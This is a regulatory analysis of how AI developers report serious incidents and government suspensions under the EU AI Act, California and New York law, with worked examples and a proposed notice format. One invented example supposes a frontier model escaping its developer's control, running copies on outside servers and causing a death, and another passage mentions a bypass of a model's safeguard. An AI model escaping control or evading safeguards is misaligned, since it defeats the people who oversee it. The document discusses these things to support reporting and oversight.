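The suspension belongs mainly in item 6, because switching off a service or negotiating its return is part of the response. It can also appear as a dated line in item 3. That item strictly covers what led to the incident, and a suspension usually comes afterwards, but the line helps the AI Office understand how the company learned of the problem and when the outputs stopped.

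The suspension does not belong in item 2, because listing it there would make the customers who lost the service look like the victims. It also does not determine the end date in item 1. If a government blocks an image generator on its own networks, people elsewhere can keep making the same pictures, so the incident continues.

Item 7 is easy to neglect. A company that has been through a suspension can use it to make a useful recommendation, such as asking the AI Office to warn other providers whose filters work the same way.

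The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, with fields that follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm Act legal notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. The firm also says it would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the template has none. A provider can put the report's status and the date of the previous report in the first line.

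High-risk systems have a separate draft template, the European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)*. It has fields for the estimated number of users affected, the expected date of the next report, and any other authority that has already received a report, along with the relevant law. It has no field for a government order, so the suspension would go in the description of the incident and the list of remedial actions.

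The draft lets a provider close a case with a final report explaining why the incident was "non-reportable". A provider can therefore file while still unsure whether an incident is reportable, which makes early reporting much less risky.

The draft could also mislead providers about when the deadline starts, because it has separate fields for when the provider detected the incident and when it became aware of its "reportability". Under Article 73, the deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the serious incident. A provider might instead count from the second date, perhaps the day its lawyers finished their memo, but the regulator will see any long gap between the two dates.

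After filing, the provider needs someone available to answer questions. In its draft guidance, the European Commission expects providers of high-risk systems to respond to authorities within 24 hours. The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

The American reports are much shorter. New York requires the same four items as California's brief form, so one text can serve both states.

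### Example 1: a blocked image generator

A country outside the EU blocks an image generator on Saturday 10 January 2026 because people are using it to make sexual pictures of real people. The case resembles Indonesia's block on Grok, but the later events are invented. The provider has signed the Code's safety and security chapter, and the generator runs on the provider's systemic-risk model. The provider searches complaints from European users and on Monday 12 January confirms that the pictures have harmed EU residents seriously enough to meet the definition of a serious incident.

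| Date | Event or deadline | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The government blocks the service | Starts no clock |
| 12 January | The provider confirms serious harm to EU residents and its model's involvement | The 15-day clock starts |
| 27 January | First report due | 12 January plus 15 days |
| 24 February | First update due | 27 January plus four weeks |
| 2 March | The provider resolves the incident | The 60-day clock starts |
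| 1 May | Final report due | 2 March plus 60 days |

The update is due on 24 February only if the provider files its first report on the last possible day. If it files on 20 January, the update is due on 17 February. The final report is due on a public holiday in much of Europe, so the provider should aim to file it by 30 April.

A government may restore access long before an incident counts as resolved. Under the Code, an incident is resolved only once the provider has taken corrective measures to repair the harm where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. If the country lifted its block on 1 February, the provider would still have to file the update due on 24 February. Updates stop once the incident is resolved, so it would not have to file one in March.

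The date most open to challenge in this timeline is 12 January. If a credible complaint from a woman in Lyon had reached the provider on 5 January, the AI Office could argue that the clock started then and that the first report was due on 20 January. The provider should record when each complaint arrived and why it didn't act sooner.

Now suppose the provider learns on 14 January that a victim in Spain has killed herself because of the pictures. It should file everything by 24 January, when the 10-day limit for reporting a death ends, even though a literal reading of the Code could let it wait until 27 January. The Code allows a provider to include similar incidents in the report on the first one, provided it meets the first one's deadline.

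No report is due under Article 73 or California's law, because neither covers sexual images that users request from an ordinary image generator.

### Example 2: the June 2026 order

Anthropic received Lutnick's order on 12 June 2026. The underlying event was a bypass of one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody has publicly shown that it led to harm. On those facts, none of the incident laws required a report.

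| Rules | Report due? | Reason | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Fable 5 as offered to the public was not a high-risk system | Serious harm from a high-risk product, once those rules apply |
| Article 55 and the Code | No | No known harm; the researchers did not reach the model's weights | Use of the bypass in a serious cyberattack (5 days) or one that caused a death (10 days) |
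| California | No | No known injury, and no sign that the model deceived Anthropic | Evidence of one of the four kinds of incident (15 days) |
| New York | No | The law was not yet in force | The same facts in 2027 would still not be reportable |

A developer that answers "no" should still write a dated note of the facts it relied on, who made the decision, and which logs it had and had not searched. Signatories of the Code must keep the relevant information they gather in tracking serious incidents for at least five years, so a note dated 15 June 2026 should be kept until at least 15 June 2031. The developer could need it sooner, because a later report on a serious incident has to include any related near misses under item 9.

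The developer also has to be ready to change its decision if it learns new facts. Suppose it had searched its logs and found on 22 June that a criminal had used the bypass to break into a company's network and steal its files. If that was a serious cybersecurity breach, the first report under the Code would have been due on 27 June. The deadline would have run from the discovery, not from the order ten days earlier. California would have required a report only if the attack also met its much narrower definition.

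Two other duties continue during a suspension. If staff keep using the model, a large frontier developer must still send California its summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The developer must also keep any promises it has made to the suspending government. On 30 June Anthropic promised to notify the US government of significant bypasses, so a similar finding in July could have required it to notify the US government but not California or the EU.

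Anthropic could have sent the AI Office a short voluntary notice anyway. A confidential note on what the bypass did would have cost little.

### Example 3: loss of control and a death

In this invented case, a developer learns on Monday 1 March 2027 that one of its frontier models has escaped its control and caused a death. The developer determines the same day that this is a critical safety incident, and a government suspends the service that afternoon. The developer has signed the Code and offers the model in California, New York and the EU.

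| Date in March 2027 | What is due | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 | Warning to the police or another appropriate authority, if the danger is imminent | 24 hours |
| Thursday 4 | Report to New York's AI office | 72 hours |
| Thursday 11 | First report to the EU's AI Office | 10 days, because someone died |
| Tuesday 16 | Report to Cal OES | 15 days |

The dates would be the same if no government had suspended the service. The developer should also check the similar law in Illinois.

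The 24-hour warning applies only if there is still imminent danger. There may be none left if the model acted through a single machine that engineers have since unplugged, but there probably is if a copy is still running on servers the developer doesn't control. The suspension may not help in that case, because it stops customers from using the service, but the escaped copy can run without it.

The warning should go to whoever can act on it, such as the police where the servers are. Neither state clearly lets a warning to the police replace the ordinary report, so the developer should send both. It should not delay the warning to polish it. A phone call followed by an email that records the time is enough to start with.

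New York's date is the most likely to be wrong. Suppose that on Friday 26 February the developer's engineers had seen a news report of the death and logs showing the model acting outside its controls. If those facts supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, the 72 hours would end on 1 March, the day the developer made its formal determination. A developer that waits for a committee to confirm an incident can therefore miss the deadline.

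The reports will differ in depth. The developer will send New York a few paragraphs written before all the facts are known, which it can amend later. The EU's AI Office should get all seven initial items by 11 March. If the developer files that day, its first update is due on 8 April. The developer could wait until 16 March to tell California, but it has little reason to, since the report it sends to New York contains everything California requires. California officials would also reasonably resent hearing about a death twelve days after their colleagues in New York.

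### Who can see the reports

Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws, so a journalist can't obtain one through a records request. However, California's attorney general or Cal OES may send a report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. A report sent to California after an order like the one in June could therefore reach the federal government, which issued that order. New York's office has similar discretion and must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general.

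The EU AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that providers submit under Article 55. The Code lets a signatory redact a report to comply with other EU law, but it doesn't mention secrecy under foreign law. A company that has received a confidential American order could therefore face a conflict between reporting the incident and keeping the order secret. It can usually avoid this by describing the fault and the shutdown without quoting the order.

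The public will get some information through annual reports. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports start a year later and can also recommend changes to the law. If California receives only one or two reports in a year, readers may easily guess which company filed them. Most suspensions will not appear in these annual reports, because a developer has nothing to file when the event behind the suspension falls outside the definition.

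### Penalties

In California, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. IRMI, a publisher of insurance and risk guidance, notes that New York's law gives private individuals no right to sue over violations.

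Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these penalties apply only to large ones. This gap is odd because a model's ability to cause a catastrophe doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

European fines can be far higher. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power began in August 2026, so the provider in Example 1 would have had to report but could not have been fined under Article 101 at the time. For systems that the AI Office alone supervises, the July 2026 amendment allows fines for breaking any applicable provision of the Act, which would include the reporting rules for high-risk systems.

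Both states also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, unless they spoke reasonably and in good faith. A company that announces on the evening of a suspension that its model poses no danger should have evidence for this, because large developers in California face the same $1 million penalty for false or misleading statements.

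### Disclosure to investors

A confidential report to Cal OES doesn't excuse a listed company from disclosing material information to its shareholders under securities law. In the United States, a listed company must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A government order is not itself a cybersecurity incident, but a suspension that cuts revenue or reveals a serious weakness may have to appear in the company's next quarterly or annual report, and many companies would announce it sooner.

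American courts have found it misleading to present a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. A company whose model a government has switched off shouldn't warn investors only that governments "could" restrict its products. Anthropic faced this question when it filed to go public in October 2026, less than four months after the export controls ended. A prospectus has to describe the material risks of buying the shares, and an order that removed two of the company's newest models worldwide is clearly one.

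A fall in a developer's share price doesn't help make an event reportable as a critical safety incident. Neither California nor New York counts lost equity value as property damage, so if a suspension cut a developer's market value by $2 billion, none of that loss would count towards the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk.

### Common errors

The company should file what it knows and add the regulator's findings in a later update. The most damaging error is to wait for those findings, which is tempting because the regulator may have better evidence and the company doesn't want to contradict it. South Korea's privacy commission published its full findings on DeepSeek more than two months after the suspension began, and Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI more than a year and a half after suspending ChatGPT. Every deadline for a first report would have passed long before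 then.

Companies may also report one event as several. When three governments block a service over the same images, a provider can end up filing three reports, with three case numbers and slightly different accounts of the same fault. The AI Office would then have to work out whether they described one problem or three. A single report with a dated line for each government's order is clearer, and if a fourth country follows, the provider can add its order in the next update.

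The opposite mistake, treating a reportable event as part of a suspension order, is rarer. The 2023 order against ChatGPT concerned privacy notices, training data, false information and age checks. The bug that exposed users' details was a separate fault with its own cause and victims. A company that filed both under the order could easily miss the deadline for reporting the bug.

Finally, a company that has told the suspending government everything may still have to report to other authorities. California and New York accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of their own only if the state has formally designated that rule and the developer has declared that it will rely on it. Otherwise, the developer still has to file the state report, even if it has given the Commerce Department a full account.

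## Whether a suspension should be reportable in its own right

Based on the public facts, no incident law required xAI to report Indonesia's block on Grok, or Anthropic to report the American order of June 2026. Regulators in other countries learned of both mainly from the press. Whether this is a gap in the law depends on whether a suspension is only a response to an incident, an incident in itself, or a separate kind of event that developers should report to other governments.

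The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, follows the first view. The OECD's monitor mostly does too, but some of its labels imply the second. Neither has adopted the third, which is so far only a theoretical option for AI, although regulators of medicines and cars already use something like it.

### A response to an incident

The AI Incident Database has the clearest rules on this point. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists suspending a system as a form of containment, alongside removing content and disabling a feature. Editors add a response, including a regulator's, to the record of the incident that caused it and don't create a new record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the database still has one incident.

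The best argument against making a suspension reportable in its own right is that a record of AI incidents should count failures of AI. Three governments blocked Grok over much the same images, but the additional blocks didn't mean there were more victims. Editors also wouldn't have to judge whether a government acted wisely.

The OECD's definitions lead to a similar result. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

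- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms, and near misses count as hazards. The harm in an ordinary incident doesn't have to be serious.

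The monitor applied these definitions consistently to the Grok blocks. OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Harmful Deepfake Content* explains that Grok's images had violated human rights and that the suspension was "a response to this harm". The harm made the episode an incident, so the label would have been the same if Indonesia had left Grok running. OECD's *Malaysia Temporarily Bans Grok AI After Harmful Content Incident* follows the same reasoning and mentions 17 complaints.

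This view works less well when there is no incident to respond to. Under the database's rules, a weakness that nobody has exploited is normally an "issue", not an incident. The Claude Fable 5 bypass would probably be an issue, so editors would have no incident record to attach the American order to. DeepSeek's data transfers might not qualify even as an issue, because the database excludes privacy failures caused by ordinary software. Preventive suspensions therefore tend to go unrecorded under this view. Foreign regulators may also find these suspensions the hardest to assess, since there are no victims to ask about.

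### An incident in itself

People come to depend on AI services, and losing one can hurt them, as it did the patient who fell ill after his clinic lost Marlow, the hypothetical health chatbot. Businesses can lose money too, and Perset and Aranda count financial harm to an organisation as harm to property. On this view, it would be strange to record a chatbot's bad advice but not the consequences of switching it off.

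The OECD's monitor has sometimes applied this reasoning to the June order. OECD's *US Government Orders Shutdown of Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) is labelled a hazard because misuse of the models could have caused harm but no harm was known. However, the monitor also labels each news article separately, and it labelled one an incident because the shutdown had disrupted businesses.

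OECD's *U.S. Export Controls on Anthropic's AI Model Disrupt South Korea's Cybersecurity Collaboration* (2026) classes the restriction itself as the hazard. South Korean companies and public bodies had been using Anthropic's model for cyber defence, and the OECD considered their loss of access a plausible cause of future harm.

These labels are hard to reconcile with the OECD's own definition, which requires the harm to result from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system. Fable 5 had not malfunctioned, and its customers lost work because they could not use it. The explanation for the article labelled an incident refers to the models' "use and availability", but the definition doesn't mention availability.

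An ordinary outage meets the definition of an incident more easily than a suspension does, because it is a malfunction. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026) describes a failure in July that led to more than 2,000 user reports and ended within an hour. If the effect on users is what matters, it would be odd for that outage to count as an incident more readily than a shutdown of almost three weeks.

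Atherton and McGregor handle outages better. They exclude an outage, however many people it affects, unless someone documents a consequential harm such as interrupted emergency care or a material financial loss. Their guide doesn't discuss government-ordered outages. If editors applied the same rule to those, the clinic patient's illness might count as an incident, but the ordinary inconvenience of losing Fable 5 would not. Editors would then record the harm a suspension does to people without treating every suspension as an AI failure.

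Treating the suspension itself as an incident would also obscure who is responsible. It could make a developer look at fault for a government's mistake, or let a developer with dangerous products blame the regulator for the "incident".

### How reliable the OECD's labels are

The monitor's labels are not the OECD's official views, as a notice on each entry states. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. They then classify each article about an event, and the event takes the most common label.

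South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek shows how unstable the results can be. The monitor has three entries for it, all dated 17 February 2025:

| Entry | Label | Languages of the listed articles |
|---|---|---|
| OECD's *South Korea Suspends DeepSeek AI Downloads Over Privacy Concerns* (2025) | Hazard | Mostly Spanish and Arabic |
| OECD's *South Korea blocks AI chatbot DeepSeek over data privacy concerns* (2025) | Incident | Italian |
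| OECD's *Chinese AI Chatbot DeepSeek Blocked Over Privacy Violations* (2025) | Incident | Polish, Hindi and Romanian |

The languages suggest that the software failed to recognise the same story in different countries' newspapers. Both groups were labelled "incident", although their articles split evenly between incident and hazard, two to two in the Italian group and ten to ten in the Polish, Hindi and Romanian group. In each group, the software classed another article as "complementary information", its category for background and policy responses. An article's classification depended largely on whether it described the data transfers as confirmed or only suspected.

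OECD's *Italy Blocks Chinese AI Chatbot DeepSeek Over Privacy Breach Fears* (2025) labels Italy's measure against DeepSeek a "hazard". Its explanation repeats word for word the one for an article published the day before, when the Italian authority had only asked DeepSeek for information, so it isn't really about the measure.

The monitor has at least four entries on the June order, all classed as hazards. The earliest, OECD's *US Government Restricts Access to Anthropic's Advanced AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), attributes the order to the bypass. But OECD's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026), dated 16 June, attributes it to unauthorised access by a South Korean telecom company with suspected Chinese ties. The summaries of the other three entries don't mention this company. A regulator that relied on the monitor that week could have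 found either explanation, depending on which entry it read.

The Grok affair has at least ten entries, dated between 5 and 27 January 2026. The OECD warns that the software is likely to treat articles published more than four days after an event as covering a separate event, which would explain some of the duplicates. Anyone who compares developers by counting entries will therefore overstate the number of incidents at a company whose troubles stay in the news for weeks.

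The OECD plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to the monitor. That would help, because an entry could then be based on what an authority decided instead of how newspapers described it.

### Foreign restrictions on medicines, cars and medical devices

Other industries had to decide long ago what a company should tell one government about trouble in another country.

Article 23 of Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, requires a company licensed to sell a medicine to inform the national authority "forthwith" of any prohibition or restriction imposed by the authorities of any country where the medicine is sold. The duty makes no exception for restrictions the company considers unjustified. The same sentence covers any other new information that might affect the assessment of the medicine's benefits and risks. Both requirements exist because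 the authority approved the medicine on the evidence available at the time and has to keep checking that the approval still makes sense.

The EU tightened related rules in 2012, after the scandal over Mediator, a diabetes drug that stayed on sale in France for years after its maker had withdrawn it in Spain and Italy. A company that stops selling a medicine in the EU must now give its reasons. It must also notify EU authorities if it withdraws the medicine elsewhere for safety or another listed reason.

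The American rule on cars is more detailed. Under Part 579 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer has five working days to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about a safety recall or similar campaign abroad. The period starts when the manufacturer decides on the recall or receives written notice that a foreign government requires one. The duty applies only if the manufacturer sells an identical or substantially similar product in the United States. If a foreign government made the decision, the manufacturer must include a copy of that decision, with an English translation if necessary. The manufacturer generally doesn't have to report the foreign recall if it is already recalling the American vehicles for the same reason.

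Congress ordered this rule in 2000, after the Firestone tyre scandal. Ford had been replacing Firestone tyres on its vehicles in Saudi Arabia, Venezuela and several other countries before the American recall, and no law required it to tell the American regulator.

Under Article 87 of Regulation (EU) 2017/745, on medical devices, the duty to report is triggered by the manufacturer's own action rather than a government's order. Manufacturers must report a "field safety corrective action", a step they take for technical or medical reasons to prevent or reduce the risk of a serious incident. This includes action outside the EU if the same device is lawfully on sale in the EU, because a device that needs fixing in one country probably needs fixing in others. The exception is when the reason for the action applies only to the device sold in the other country. Except in urgent cases, the manufacturer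 must report before it acts. The EU adopted the regulation after a French company was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone, a case that exposed weak supervision of devices already on the market.

### How well the comparison fits

A rule like the one for medicines would have made Indonesia's block on Grok notifiable at once, while a rule like the one for devices would have applied only when X changed Grok's safeguards. A rule like the one for cars might never have applied to Italy's measure against DeepSeek, which concerned data law, not safety. The medicines rule fits AI suspensions best, because the government's restriction triggers it and nobody has to decide first whether the product is defective.

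The case for notification is in one respect stronger for AI than for cars, because a chatbot like Grok has much the same faults everywhere, whereas carmakers often sell different versions of a car in different countries.

The comparison with drug regulation is weakest on governments' motives. Drug regulators usually restrict a medicine because of evidence about its safety, quality or effectiveness. Governments also block online services to silence critics or pressure a company. A Turkish court ordered some of Grok's output blocked for insulting the president, and some critics saw the June order as retaliation against Anthropic. If a notice implied fault, a government could damage a company's reputation abroad by blocking its service at home.

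A duty to notify should therefore be neutral. The law could say that a notice isn't an admission and that regulators may not treat the suspension alone as evidence of a breach. It should not exempt political suspensions, because companies would be tempted to call any unwelcome order political. It is safer to require notice of every suspension and let the recipient read the government's reasons.

Notices might also help bans to spread. The Philippines acted against Grok partly because Indonesia and Malaysia had done so, and regulators could read an official notice as an invitation to do the same. But they hear about most suspensions anyway, and a notice that separates a government's allegations from confirmed facts gives them less reason to copy a neighbour than a newspaper headline does.

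Another difference is that a medicines authority can change or withdraw its approval, while in most countries nobody licenses chatbots. A notice is of little use unless an official has the job of reading it. It would be sensible to start by sending notices to the offices that the EU, California and New York have chosen to receive AI incident reports.

Reporting suspensions would be a small burden. The main Italian, Korean, Southeast Asian and American cases comprise seven measures against four developers in a little over three years. A full count would be higher, but a one-page notice would still take far less work than an incident report. To limit the number of notices, the duty should cover only national measures that stop people from using a whole service or one of its main functions, and not orders to remove individual posts.

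The developer should send the notice, because it is often the only party that deals with both the suspending government and the EU. The suspending government may know its reasons best, and governments within the EU already notify each other of many measures under the AI Act. But the Act doesn't require Indonesia or the United States to explain a suspension to the EU, and a government that blocks a chatbot to silence criticism has little reason to volunteer the details. Since the developer may play the problem down, the notice should give the government's reasons separately from the developer's view of them.

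Developers could begin by reporting suspensions voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses voluntary channels alongside mandatory thresholds, and a short notice suits a voluntary channel. But a purely voluntary system would probably miss the companies that regulators most need to hear from. DeepSeek told Italy that European law didn't apply to it, so it probably wouldn't have volunteered a notice about its suspension in South Korea. If voluntary notices prove useful, lawmakers should make them compulsory.

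### A minimal notice

The OECD's standard form for reporting AI incidents is a natural starting point, but it doesn't fit a suspension well. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The form has no field for a government order, and it makes the date and country optional, though both are essential in a notice of suspension. It also requires a choice of severity and type of harm. A developer may be unable to make that choice in the first few days, and making it could make the notice look like a confession.

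A notice of suspension needs only eight items:

1. the service and models affected, and whether the developer offers them in the recipient's country;
2. the authority, the legal power it used and the date;
3. who lost access, including people the order did not cover;
4. the authority's reasons in its own words, with a copy of the order if the developer may share it;
5. what the developer has confirmed, including any known harm, and what it hasn't yet checked;
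6. whether the developer is complying or appealing, and what would end the suspension;
7. any incident reports it has filed about the underlying event;
8. a contact and the date of the next update.

A standard sentence at the top should state that the notice doesn't imply fault by the developer or approval of the government's action.

A deadline of five working days, as for cars, would be too long. The Philippine block began on Friday 16 January 2026 and ended the following Wednesday, so the developer could have sent its notice after the service was back. With a deadline of two working days, the notice would have been due on Tuesday 20 January. The period should start when the developer learns of the suspension, because a government that blocks a service on its own networks may never tell the developer. The developer should send a second notice when the suspension ends.

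The table shows what the notices for Indonesia's block and the June order could have contained on their due dates. Some details about Grok come from the OECD's *Grok AI Misused for Non-Consensual Sexual Images, Triggers Regulatory Action*, which collects Indonesian press reports.

| Item | Indonesia's block on Grok, due Tuesday 13 January 2026 | The American order, due Tuesday 16 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
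| Service and models | Grok; users in the recipient's country have the same image generator | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5; no longer available anywhere |
| Authority, power and date | Communications ministry; Ministerial Regulation No. 5 of 2020; 10 January | Commerce Department; export controls; 12 June |
| Who lost access | People in Indonesia, through a network block | The order covered foreign nationals; Anthropic cut off all customers |
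| Stated reasons | Inadequate controls against sexual images based on real people's photographs | No details in the letter; officials spoke of a way past a safeguard |
| Confirmed facts | People had made such images; the number of victims was unknown; X had limited image generation to paying users | The demonstration Anthropic had seen found known software flaws; no known harm; state whether anyone has searched the logs |
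| Status | The ministry has asked X for an explanation; Malaysia has also blocked Grok | Anthropic is complying, disputes the finding and is talking to officials |
| Incident reports | List any filed in the EU or elsewhere | None required on the known facts |
| Next update | When access returns, or sooner if xAI identifies victims elsewhere | When access returns, or sooner if the facts change |

The Grok notice would have given a European regulator a practical reason to act, because the same generator was available to Europeans. The regulator could have asked xAI whether limiting the feature to paying users had worked. One Indonesian outlet reported at the time that the limit had not worked and that Grok was still producing harmful images on a significant scale.

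The notice about the June order would mainly have prevented confusion. It was due the day the OECD's monitor attributed the order to a South Korean telecom company. The AI Office would have had Anthropic's written account and could have asked whether the bypass affected the company's reasons for considering Fable 5 safe.

That account would also have been incomplete, because Anthropic didn't mention the exploit code until 30 June. The duty should therefore require developers to correct a notice as soon as they learn it was wrong or left out something important, even while the suspension is in force.
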